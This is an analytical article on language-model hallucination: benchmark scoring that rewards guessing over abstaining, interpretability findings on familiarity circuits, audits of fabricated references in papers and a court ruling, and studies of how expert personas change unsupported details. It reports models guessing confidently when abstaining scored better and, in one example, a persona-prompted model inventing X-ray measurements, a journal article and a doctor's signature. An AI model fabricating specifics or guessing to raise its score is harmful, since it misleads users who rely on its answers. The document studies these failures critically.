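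Another objection concerns the definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version avoids this result by dividing plausible statements into valid ones and errors, but it takes the division as given. It also counts a biography as one error whether it has one wrong date or twenty, an acknowledged simplification.

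In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The theory supports the idea that the facts models get wrong should be the rarely mentioned ones, but measuring that takes experiments with real models.

### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks the fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the epidemiologist's guess at a sample size has a 1 percent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.01 points on average and abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

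One proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, which is worse than abstaining.

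*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, tests the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered a question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This check reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would have favoured models without it. Once the prompt stated the scoring rule, the same kind of check improved the scores.

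Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, even though the prompt included the rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means more than one wrong answer for every three correct ones.

This is good evidence that leading models guessed too much for the stakes they had been given, but weaker evidence about the cause. The argument shows that guessing raises scores under common grading rules, but not how much of any model's guessing those rules cause, and developers don't always follow the incentive. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

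In the spring of 2026, leading models still differed in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The blog Live in the Future reported hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have since replaced all three. If a model failed to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 86 percent would mean about 34 wrong answers and 6 abstentions, while 36 percent would mean about 14 wrong answers and 26 abstentions.

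### How a familiar name turns off "I don't know"

Inside at least one model, the default is to decline to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They divided its internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, and traced how features strengthen or suppress one another. A circuit is a connected group of features that performs some task.

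Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, with no conversation around them, the model produced "pickleball". When a user asked the Assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, the response was an apology that it could find no record of such a person. Features related to sport still made the name of a sport more likely, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them.

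The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever the text is formatted as a conversation between a user and the Assistant. Unfamiliar names strengthen them. Michael Jordan's name instead activates features for familiar people and for questions with known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model then outputs "basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most changes had to be very strong to have a visible effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they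 have found only part of the mechanism.

The circuit responds to familiarity, which is only a rough guide to whether the network has stored the answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question too.

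So the name was familiar enough for the network to attempt an answer, and it then generated a plausible one from what it had stored about Karpathy's field. The epidemiologist's reference could have arisen similarly. Asthma and damp housing are familiar topics, and that familiarity might suppress the "can't answer" features even if the network has stored no particular study. Nobody has traced this for the running example, and the published case concerns a person's name rather than a topic.

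Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related signals with a different method. They identified directions in a network's internal activity that indicate whether it recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. The two independent findings make it more likely that recognition helps determine whether a model declines to answer, but neither shows that every confabulation begins with a familiar name.

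### Recall improves with citation count

If models are less reliable on rarely mentioned facts, they should reproduce famous papers better than obscure ones. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics. The prompt specified separate fields for authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages, and told the model to leave a field empty if it was unsure. Niimi checked all 100 references by hand against Google Scholar.

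Of the 100 references, only 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no known paper. Checking only whether each paper existed would have passed 83 references, most of which contained an error.

For the references that matched a real paper, Niimi scored how closely the generated text resembled the true record, with 1 being a near-perfect match. The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. According to Niimi, recall starts to improve at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduces records almost word for word.

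These thresholds are less sharp than they sound. The fitted line is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

The study gives an average similarity of about 0.53 for papers with 90 citations, 0.75 for those with 1,200 and 0.94 for those with 10,000. One reference scored 0.80 even though it had invented co-authors and the wrong journal, volume and page range. A model is therefore far from certain to correctly reproduce the reference for a paper with 1,200 citations.

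Titles and first authors also became reliable first as citations increased. Journals, volumes and page numbers needed many more citations, and Niimi found that publication years remained essentially unlearned. Even highly cited papers could blend together when their titles and authors overlapped. On this evidence, the epidemiologist could name a real asthma study and still give the wrong year, so a correct title is weak evidence that the year, volume or page numbers are right.

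Citation counts are a proxy here for how often a paper appears in the training data, which outsiders can't measure directly. The papers also came from the model's own output, which skewed toward famous ones, with a median of 818 citations, far more than a typical paper has. A request for obscure papers might well produce worse results. Similarly, *SciHorizon-Gene* (2026), a benchmark for questions about genes, reports that models tend to hallucinate about genes that have little information in databases.

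### How often models fabricate references

Measured rates of fabrication differ widely between models. In an early study that later papers use as a baseline, Walters and Wilder found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. In the largest comparison of more recent models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Half of the main prompts asked for "recent and influential" work and half for "seminal and foundational" work. Naser ran each prompt three times.

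The models produced 69,557 references. A program searched three scholarly databases for each one and scored the match from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60 percent of the score and the authors and year for 20 percent each. In the main results, Naser treats any reference scoring below 80 as fabricated. Fabrication rates ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

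The design allows comparisons within model families.

| Comparison | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Older and newer OpenAI model | GPT-4o-mini, 45.3% | GPT-5-mini, 11.4% |
| Older and newer Anthropic model | Claude Haiku 3.5, 48.8% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 56.8% |
| Smaller and larger OpenAI model | GPT-5-nano, 23.3% | GPT-5-mini, 11.4% |
| Smaller and larger Meta model | Llama 4 Scout, 49.4% | Llama 4 Maverick, 33.5% |

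The larger model did better in both size comparisons, but newer models were not always better. Many of the models Naser tested were small or cheap versions at the time, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the figures don't describe the best models of that time or the models of late 2026.

The fabrication rates are probably also too high. Naser had another model, with web search, check a sample of the results. Of 75 references that the program had classed as fabricated, 8 turned out to be real. Of 75 that had scored between 65 and 79, which the main results also count as fabricated, 71 were real. Correcting for the first problem alone would lower Claude Haiku 4.5's rate to about 51 percent, and correcting for both would lower it further.

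All ten models fabricated more when the prompt asked for recent work. This fits the pattern in Niimi's data, since recent papers have had less time to gather citations and mentions. The size of the difference is uncertain because the rates Naser reports, 74.1 percent for recent work and 55.0 percent for foundational work, are both well above the 41.7 percent that the totals for the ten models imply.

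Fabrication rates also vary by topic. Naser describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 percent of its references on major depression and 28 to 29 percent on less widely known conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder.

Naser also put the same topics to the models without asking for references, and the program found no formal citations in 3,030 replies. This control shows that these models rarely volunteer a formal reference. Naser's conclusion that requests for citations cause the fabrication, and that it isn't an intrinsic tendency of the models, is too broad because the program didn't look for invented dates, names or percentages, which models can produce without being asked for references. The control also doesn't show what happens when a prompt assigns a role whose holders habitually cite studies.

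### Fabricated references in papers and in court

People who use models can catch false references before they publish. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how many remain in papers. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and PubMed Central, which holds published journal articles. They then searched for each title in large scholarly databases, cleaned up the titles that had no match, and searched for those again, using Google Scholar last.

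Some references had no match even before chatbots became common, because of typing errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues used the period up to late 2022 as a baseline and attributed only the later increase to language models. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

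These percentages are far below Naser's because they are shares of a different total. Naser counted only references that a model had generated, while Zhao and colleagues counted every reference in a paper, including the many that authors had found and checked. Their method can't prove that a model invented any particular reference, but the excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI. Most affected papers had a few false references among many real ones, as one would expect if authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking each one.

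Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. When they followed bioRxiv papers into journals, 85.3 percent of the false references were still in the published versions.

Author names in the false references were less likely than usual to match any real researcher. When they did match, the researchers had 68.8 percent more publications than those named in comparable real references. Prominent researchers' names appear more often in training data, so a network has more chances to learn them and can attach them to papers those researchers never wrote. A famous name therefore doesn't guarantee that a reference is real, though readers may be more suspicious of an unfamiliar one like Tervonen.

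These published references are not evidence about what models recall without searching, because many authors use models that can search. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, which Zhao and colleagues suggest may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants.

On 29 October 2026, England's High Court ruled in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* on the Crown Prosecution Service's decision to continue prosecuting a child. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the written record of the decision cited *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 three times. That case does not exist, but the citation has the standard form, with the names of the parties, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number.

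The prosecutor told the court that she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. They did not explain how the reference got into the record. The Guardian reported that it understood the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

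If that is right, the model had outside text to draw on when it answered, so the false reference reveals little about what its network had stored. The reports also don't mention anyone telling the model to speak as a lawyer, so an ordinary search was apparently enough to produce a precise reference to a case that no court had decided.

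## How expert roles affect fabrication rates

If the operator of the health website deleted only the line about the senior epidemiologist, the parent might receive fewer false details. Most experiments on expert roles can't show whether this would happen, because they measure how often a model picks the right answer in an exam. The closest study of details in free text found small effects, but its researchers did not check those details against outside sources.

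### Accuracy, count and share

An expert role could change how many questions a model answers correctly on a fixed test, how many specifics it includes in each answer, or what share of those specifics is false. Any one of these can change without the others changing.

In an invented example, the model answers the parent's question many times, with and without the role.

| | No role | Expert role |
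|---|---|---|
| Specifics per reply | 4 | 12 |
| Share of specifics that are false | 25% | 25% |
| False specifics per reply, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Replies with at least one false specific | 68% | 97% |

The last row assumes that each specific has an independent 25 percent chance of being false, so the chance that at least one of n specifics is false is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. The expert's details are as reliable as the ordinary assistant's, but the parent receives three times as many false ones. An accuracy test that recorded only whether the model gave the right answer about asthma would miss this increase.

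Someone deciding whether to believe one detail needs the fabrication rate, but someone copying the whole reply into a leaflet should care more about the number of fabrications. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. In Naser's audit, which gave every model the same prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher fabrication rate than Llama 4 Scout. But Scout produced more fabricated references, 4,421 against 3,885, because it gave about 2,100 more references in total.

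Common scores for long answers can hide the count. *FActScore* (2023) splits an answer into short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the share that a chosen source supports. It comes with a warning that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or abstaining more often. *FactCorrector* (2026) also describes a score, F1@K, that rewards answers for containing more supported facts. If an answer has n facts, of which S have support, then

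precision = S/n and recall = min(S/K, 1)

where K is a target number of supported facts. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. With K set at 9, the reply without a role in the example (3 supported facts out of 4) scores 0.46, and the expert's reply (9 out of 12) scores 0.86. The role nearly doubles the score while tripling the number of false details.

Abstention complicates the comparison further. On average,

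false specifics per question = a × n × q

where a is the share of questions the model answers, n the average number of specifics per answer and q the share of those specifics that are false. Suppose a model without a role answers 60 of 100 questions with four specifics each, a quarter of them false. That makes 60 false specifics out of 240. With a role, it also answers 30 questions that it would otherwise have declined. It knows less about these, and 60 percent of their specifics are false, which adds 72 false specifics out of 120. The overall share rises from 25 to about 37 percent, although nothing has changed on the original 60 questions.

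### The same tasks with and without a role

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, come closest to the comparison the website's operator needs. They started from real conversations in which a user had given a chat model a role and then a task. For each one, they wrote two prompts that were identical except that only one included the role. One pair, for example, differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". They discarded tasks that depended on the role, and added the same formatting rules, such as a ban on commas, to both prompts. Another model then played the user for up to five turns. Each of the eight models they tested produced about 1,340 conversations with a role and as many without.

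One of the study's measures, non-fabrication, covers specifics that neither the prompt nor the conversation supports, including citations, statistics, named entities, web addresses and quotations. For each task, a language model wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions based on the prompt without the role. The largest Qwen model in the study then applied these questions to both versions of the answer. Each answer's score, from 1 to 5, depends on the share of questions it passed, with 5 meaning it passed them all.

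| Model | Without role | With role | Change, as % of 5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.631 | 4.509 | −2.45 | < 0.0001 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.698 | 4.618 | −1.60 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.734 | 4.737 | +0.05 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.780 | 4.746 | −0.67 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.884 | 4.930 | +0.91 | < 0.0001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.780 | 4.732 | −0.95 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.720 | 4.640 | −1.59 | < 0.0001 |
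| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.800 | 4.758 | −0.84 | 0.027 |

Scores fell in six models and rose in two. Five of the falls and one of the rises were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Three of the falls and the rise in GPT-5.4 would remain significant at a threshold of 0.05/8, which corrects for the eight tests.

All the changes are small. The published percentages are each change divided by 5, which slightly understates the effect because the scale starts at 1. The smallest Qwen model passed about 91 percent of the questions without a role and 88 percent with one.

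Ji and colleagues did not run searches to check whether any of the specifics were true. If the epidemiologist correctly cited a real study from memory, the citation would count against her just as an invented one would. The score therefore measures unsupported specifics, not confabulations. A role that helped a model recall more real studies could lower the score while making the answers more informative. Ji and colleagues warn against treating the score as a measure of verified hallucination.

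The judging adds uncertainty. Three people who applied the same questions agreed only moderately with the judge on non-fabrication, with kappa values of 0.49 to 0.63 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Four judge models rescored 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model. The non-fabrication score fell with all four, by between 0.02 and 0.20 points on the five-point scale, and the study's main judge gave the smallest figure. At least for this model, the direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

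In a separate test on six of the models, a judge compared answers written with and without the role and chose the one that fabricated less. It preferred the answer with the role in only 22 to 36 percent of comparisons. The figure was 30 percent for Qwen3.5-35B, even though that model's average score had barely changed. A win rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answer is. A judge comparing answers side by side may also notice mainly that the longer one contains more unsupported details.

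### Why longer answers score worse

Roles made answers longer, especially in the Qwen models. A longer answer has more chances to lose points on this score, because many of the questions test for a certain kind of unsupported detail and a single instance can be enough to fail. The last row of the invented example shows this.

Ji and colleagues tested in two ways whether answer length affected the results for the Qwen family. Across all pairs of answers, the average change in non-fabrication was −0.06. Among pairs in which the answer with the role was within 20 percent of the other answer's length, the change was +0.05. A regression that adjusted for the difference in length gave −0.009, which was not statistically significant. The role therefore had no clear effect among answers of similar length.

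This partly resembles the example in which the count rises and the share stays the same. However, the score is neither a count nor a share, and two answers of equal length can contain very different numbers of specifics. The analysis also covers only the Qwen models, so it doesn't explain the falls in Gemini, Claude and Llama.

Adjusting for length does not make the extra details harmless either. The role causes the added length, so Ji and colleagues treat length as a step on the path from role to unsupported detail, not as a nuisance to remove. The parent reads the epidemiologist's whole reply, however long it is. The adjusted figure matters more for deciding whether a sentence in an expert's voice deserves less trust than the same sentence from the Assistant persona, and this evidence gives no sign that it does.

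Keeping the role but forbidding citations may not work well. In the study, adding a role lowered the share of prompts on which a model obeyed every formatting rule by 17 to 30 points in all eight models, and adjusting for length made almost no difference. The largest drops involved rules about the body of the text, such as forbidden words and required keywords. A rule like "cite no studies" also governs the body of the text, but the experiment didn't test it.

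### Statistics, names and later turns

Ji and colleagues classified 321 failures by hand according to the type of unsupported detail. All came from the largest Qwen model when it had a role, and they made up 7.3 percent of its responses. Unsupported statistics accounted for 32.7 percent of the failures and named entities or institutions for 25.2 percent, followed by technical resources, then studies or citations, then web addresses. The epidemiologist's 37 percent would count as an unsupported statistic. There was no matching classification of failures without a role, so these figures can't show whether roles lead to unsupported statistics more than to other kinds of unsupported detail.

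A role can change whether a model agrees to answer at all, as one extreme case shows. A user requested a long, precise medical case study of a woman with hip and spine problems, with references to relevant images. Without a role, the model declined to refer to images that did not exist and offered a modified version. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study, including angles supposedly measured on X-rays. In later turns it added a 2022 journal article by Smith and Doe and the signature of a Dr. A. Vance. The non-fabrication score fell from 5.0 to 2.6, while the scores for expert depth and task completion both rose from 1.0 to 5.0.

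The refusal contained almost no specifics, so it had little chance of failing a test for unsupported ones. Here the role affects fabrication by changing both a, the share of questions answered, and the number of details given. This case was chosen because it is extreme, so it can't show how often this happens.

Non-fabrication scores also fell as conversations went on. In the four Qwen models, they dropped by 7.1 to 8.3 points between the first and second turns and had not returned to their starting level by the fifth. Answers with a role scored lower than those without one at every turn. The judge scored each turn together with everything before it, so a made-up statistic in the first reply could lower the score at every later turn even if the model added nothing new. The decline therefore shows that unsupported details stay in the conversation, where the user and the model can both build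 on them, but not that the model invents them more often in later turns.

The conversations in the two versions also differ after the first turn, because the simulated user responds to what the model wrote. An expert persona's detailed first answer may lead the user to ask more detailed follow-up questions, which call for more specifics.

### A fall in exam scores

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report a larger effect on a different kind of test. They used MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy was 71.6 percent without a role, 68.0 percent with a minimal role, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3 percent with a role description of about 150 tokens. On the full test, that would mean about 500 more wrong answers with the minimal role and about 740 more with the longer description.

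Both figures come from a multiple-choice test, so neither is a fabrication rate. The model wrote no answers, so it had no opportunity to invent a study or a sample size. Instead, a program recorded whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability. The right answer was always among the options, and the model could not abstain. A model that had never stored the answer could still eliminate two options and guess between the others. In free text, the same gap in knowledge could lead to a confabulation, a vague answer or an admission of ignorance.

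Hu and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that a role activates an instruction-following mode at the expense of factual recall. But replacing the default system prompt with an empty one, which contains no instructions to interfere with recall, lowered accuracy in all four models they tested, by 0.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 4.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the accuracy Llama loses when given a role may therefore come from losing a familiar prompt, which would happen with any replacement.

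The largest drop in accuracy is even harder to explain as a failure of recall. Hu and colleagues had no matching expert for social science questions, so they used a helpful assistant role, and Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3 to 21.8 percent. A model that recalled nothing and guessed among four letters would score about 25 percent, and with thousands of questions, a lower score is unlikely to be bad luck. More plausibly, the prompt made the model favour certain letters regardless of the question. The same role reduced Llama's accuracy on a mixed group of other subjects by only about 6 points, from 74.2 to 68.0 percent, whereas a general switch away from recall should have caused a large drop in both groups.

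Qwen's results are also hard to reconcile with the paper's separate finding that expert roles reduced accuracy in all four groups of subjects. In the main table, Qwen scored 68.3 percent in science and 63.6 percent in the humanities, both with the matching expert role and without a role. All of its losses came from the two groups in which the "expert" was the helpful assistant.

Expert roles may still interfere somewhat with recall. Llama also lost 14 to 15 points on science and humanities questions when given genuine expert roles. But the test can't distinguish a failure to recall facts from a distorted preference for certain answer letters. Shuffling the options and having the model write out its answers would help separate the two.

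Hu and colleagues also scored written answers on the benchmark MT-Bench. Roles lowered the average score in humanities by 0.20 points out of 10 and raised it in science and technology by 0.60. They attribute the fall to damaged recall and the rise to better formatting. But each category has only ten questions, and a change of 0.20 is well within the noise. The models were also small, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of any effect in today's leading models is unknown.

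### Other tests of expert roles

Larger comparisons have mostly found little change in accuracy. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zheng and colleagues that tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit. That paper also used multiple-choice questions.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine open models on 27 tasks involving facts, reasoning and mathematics. Some expert roles were general, and others were specific to each question. For a question about the ancient Aegean, the role might be an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilization. Depending on the model and the type of role, expert roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 percent of tasks. But with the narrowest expert roles, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma did worse on 22 percent of tasks, twice the share on which it did better.

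Irrelevant details sometimes mattered more than expertise. Telling a model its name or its favourite colour reduced accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure comes from the most harmful of twelve names or six colours, so it overstates the effect of a typical name or colour. Even so, comparing an expert role with no role can't show that expertise caused the difference, because an irrelevant sentence might have had a similar effect.

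The study of accuracy closest to the epidemiologist role is *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had six models answer medical exam questions in each of seven doctor roles, from medical student to expert. They also tested a plain medical prompt and irrelevant sentences such as "This is a sentence." Accuracy with the doctor roles differed from accuracy with the other prompts by less than 2 percent on two of the three question sets, and hardly at all on the third. Most differences were not statistically significant.

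Assigning a more senior role did not consistently help either. On MedQA, a benchmark based on licensing exams, GPT-4o scored 80.2 percent in the role of a medical student and 78.2 percent as an expert doctor, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.4 and 89.8 percent. The exam format again prevented the models from inventing medical details.

Free-text answers can sound more expert without becoming more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions, and a second model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

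| | No role | General expert | Best-matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Expertise depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |

For the last column, a program searched a collection of 38 detailed roles and another model chose the most suitable one. These answers were also substantially longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. The pattern fits the idea that a role adds detail without improving reliability. But Xiao and colleagues didn't count false details, and one wrong sample size in a long, sensible answer could easily go undetected in a general accuracy rating.

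### False citations and abstention

Researchers could measure the effect of an expert role directly by asking a model the same closed-book questions with and without the role, then checking every citation it produced. There appears to be no adequate study of this kind on current models. Some existing studies come close in one respect but lack another essential element.

The audit by Naser had no expert role in its design, and the personas that Simhi and colleagues used were users asking for help.

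*Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety, and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (2024) measured invented names under expert roles. With one expert role, ChatGPT's error rate for names was 5.64 percent when the starting text was factual and 15.66 percent when it was not. Combining answers from several experts reduced these rates to 4.54 and 9.45 percent. Both conditions used expert roles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding one. The measure also covers only names, which leaves out most of a citation.

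Evidence on abstention is just as indirect. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that a system prompt could make models abstain more often on questions they should decline, without much reducing how often they answered other questions. The prompt listed situations that call for abstention and told the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but it didn't give the model a professional identity.

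Confident wording can make a model less likely to abstain when evidence is inconclusive. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how models responded to evidence after an earlier turn had stated a claim. When the evidence neither supported nor contradicted the claim, a confident statement in the assistant's own voice reduced abstention by 31.9 percentage points in Google's Gemma and 6.7 in OpenAI's gpt-oss, compared with no such statement. Another model, Nemotron, almost never abstained in any condition.

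A confident first reply in an expert role might similarly make the model less likely to abstain later in the conversation. This is a conjecture, because the experiment supplied documents and involved no expert role. The effect also varied greatly between models, so a result from one model would not reliably predict the effect in others.

### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs closed-book questions about topics ranging from famous to obscure. Some questions should concern invented conditions on which no research exists, so that abstaining is the only correct response. Every prompt should keep the model's default system prompt, followed by one of these additions:

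| Addition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline |
| "You are a senior epidemiologist." | Effect of a bare expert role |
| A long description of the epidemiologist | Effect of a more detailed role |
| "You are a senior pastry chef." | Effect of an irrelevant profession |
| Neutral text as long as the detailed role | Effect of extra text alone |

The long description of the epidemiologist should not include instructions to be careful or to admit uncertainty. Hu and colleagues' detailed science role includes an instruction to separate established facts from speculation, which could change the answers regardless of the profession. A separate test should measure the effect of such an instruction with and without the role.

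Each question should come in three versions. The first asks for an explanation without mentioning sources, to test whether the role prompts a model to volunteer citations. The second asks for supporting evidence but leaves the number of references open. The third asks for exactly three references but allows the model to decline. Fixing the number of references is the most direct way to separate the share of details that are false from the number of false details, because a longer answer can't include more references.

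Researchers should sample several answers to each prompt at an ordinary temperature. People who don't know which prompt produced an answer should check its references against scholarly databases and examine by hand any without an apparent match. They should also compare each statistic with the paper cited for it, since a model can attribute a made-up result to a real study. Recording the model's internal activity during the same runs would show whether the expert role strengthens a pattern already linked to hallucination.

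The sample must be large enough to detect a modest effect. Suppose 20 percent of references are false without a role and 25 percent with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level, a simple comparison needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

references in each condition. References in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the real requirement is higher. With three references per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, it rises by 40 percent, to about 1,530 references from 510 answers. That is well within reach for a study on the scale of Naser's.

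Researchers should report the share of questions answered, the number of specifics per answer, the share of specifics that are false, and the average number of false specifics per question. They should also report the false share separately for questions that the model answered in every condition. If only the number of specifics rises, limiting references would remove much of the harm. If the false share rises even with three references per answer, a citation from the model in an expert role deserves less trust than one from the same model without a role. If the main change is that the model answers questions as an epidemiologist that it would decline as an ordinary assistant, the operator needs a prompt that makes it decline them again, because a shorter reply could still contain an invented study.

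## What a role changes inside the network

The line about a senior epidemiologist changes the network's internal activity, which the network computes afresh for every token, but not its weights. Researchers can record this activity in open models, and their experiments partly show how a role affects it.

### Can a role add a stored fact?

The same role prompt precedes every parent's question, so it can't supply the sample size of one particular study. If the model reliably gives the right number when assigned the role, that number must come from its weights. On this argument, a role can affect only which stored facts appear in a reply.

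One objection is that storage isn't all or nothing. People usually retrieve a fact from a network by prompting it, and some prompts work better than others. Suppose a model gives the right year for a real study 5 percent of the time when asked plainly, 40 percent when the question names the journal, and 90 percent when it also includes half the title. The weights are the same each time, so whether the year counts as stored depends on how many hints the test includes.

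Failures of recall are common even in large models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested, but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when answering directly and 11 to 12 percent even when they generated reasoning first. Recall was harder for less popular facts and depended on the direction of the question. For example, a model might name a book's author but fail to name the book when given the author.

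The objection therefore allows that a role could help. A line about epidemiology might cue the model to recall a weakly stored fact about asthma research. But no cue can recover a number that isn't stored in the weights, and the model can't have learned any numbers from the study by Tervonen and Adeyemi because that study doesn't exist.

### Right answers that a model doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turn this idea of degrees into a measurement. They collect many possible answers to a question, score each one, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The degree of knowledge is

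K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities of the model's output. For an internal score, the researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the network's internal activity whether an answer is correct. If the internal score gives a higher K than any external one, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

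In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Of the six candidate answers, two were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Source of the score | Highest-scoring answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
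| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

In the full study, the researchers asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external score, though the gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. A fact's absence from a large sample therefore does not prove that the weights lack it.

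"Hidden knowledge" is a generous name for some of these cases, because the network could recognise the correct answer but not produce it, so the researchers had to add it to the list. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy rose to 32.0 percent when the researchers added the correct answers that the models had failed to generate. A perfect K doesn't imply much certainty. In the Volvo example, the two highest probabilities of being correct that the probe gave were 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and only 0.080 for "Volvo".

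The definition also calls for testing every wording of a question, but the study used only one to save computing time. The study does rule out one simple explanation, that the probe just favours answers the model is likely to generate. In that case, the probe would have ranked the answers the model never generated lowest.

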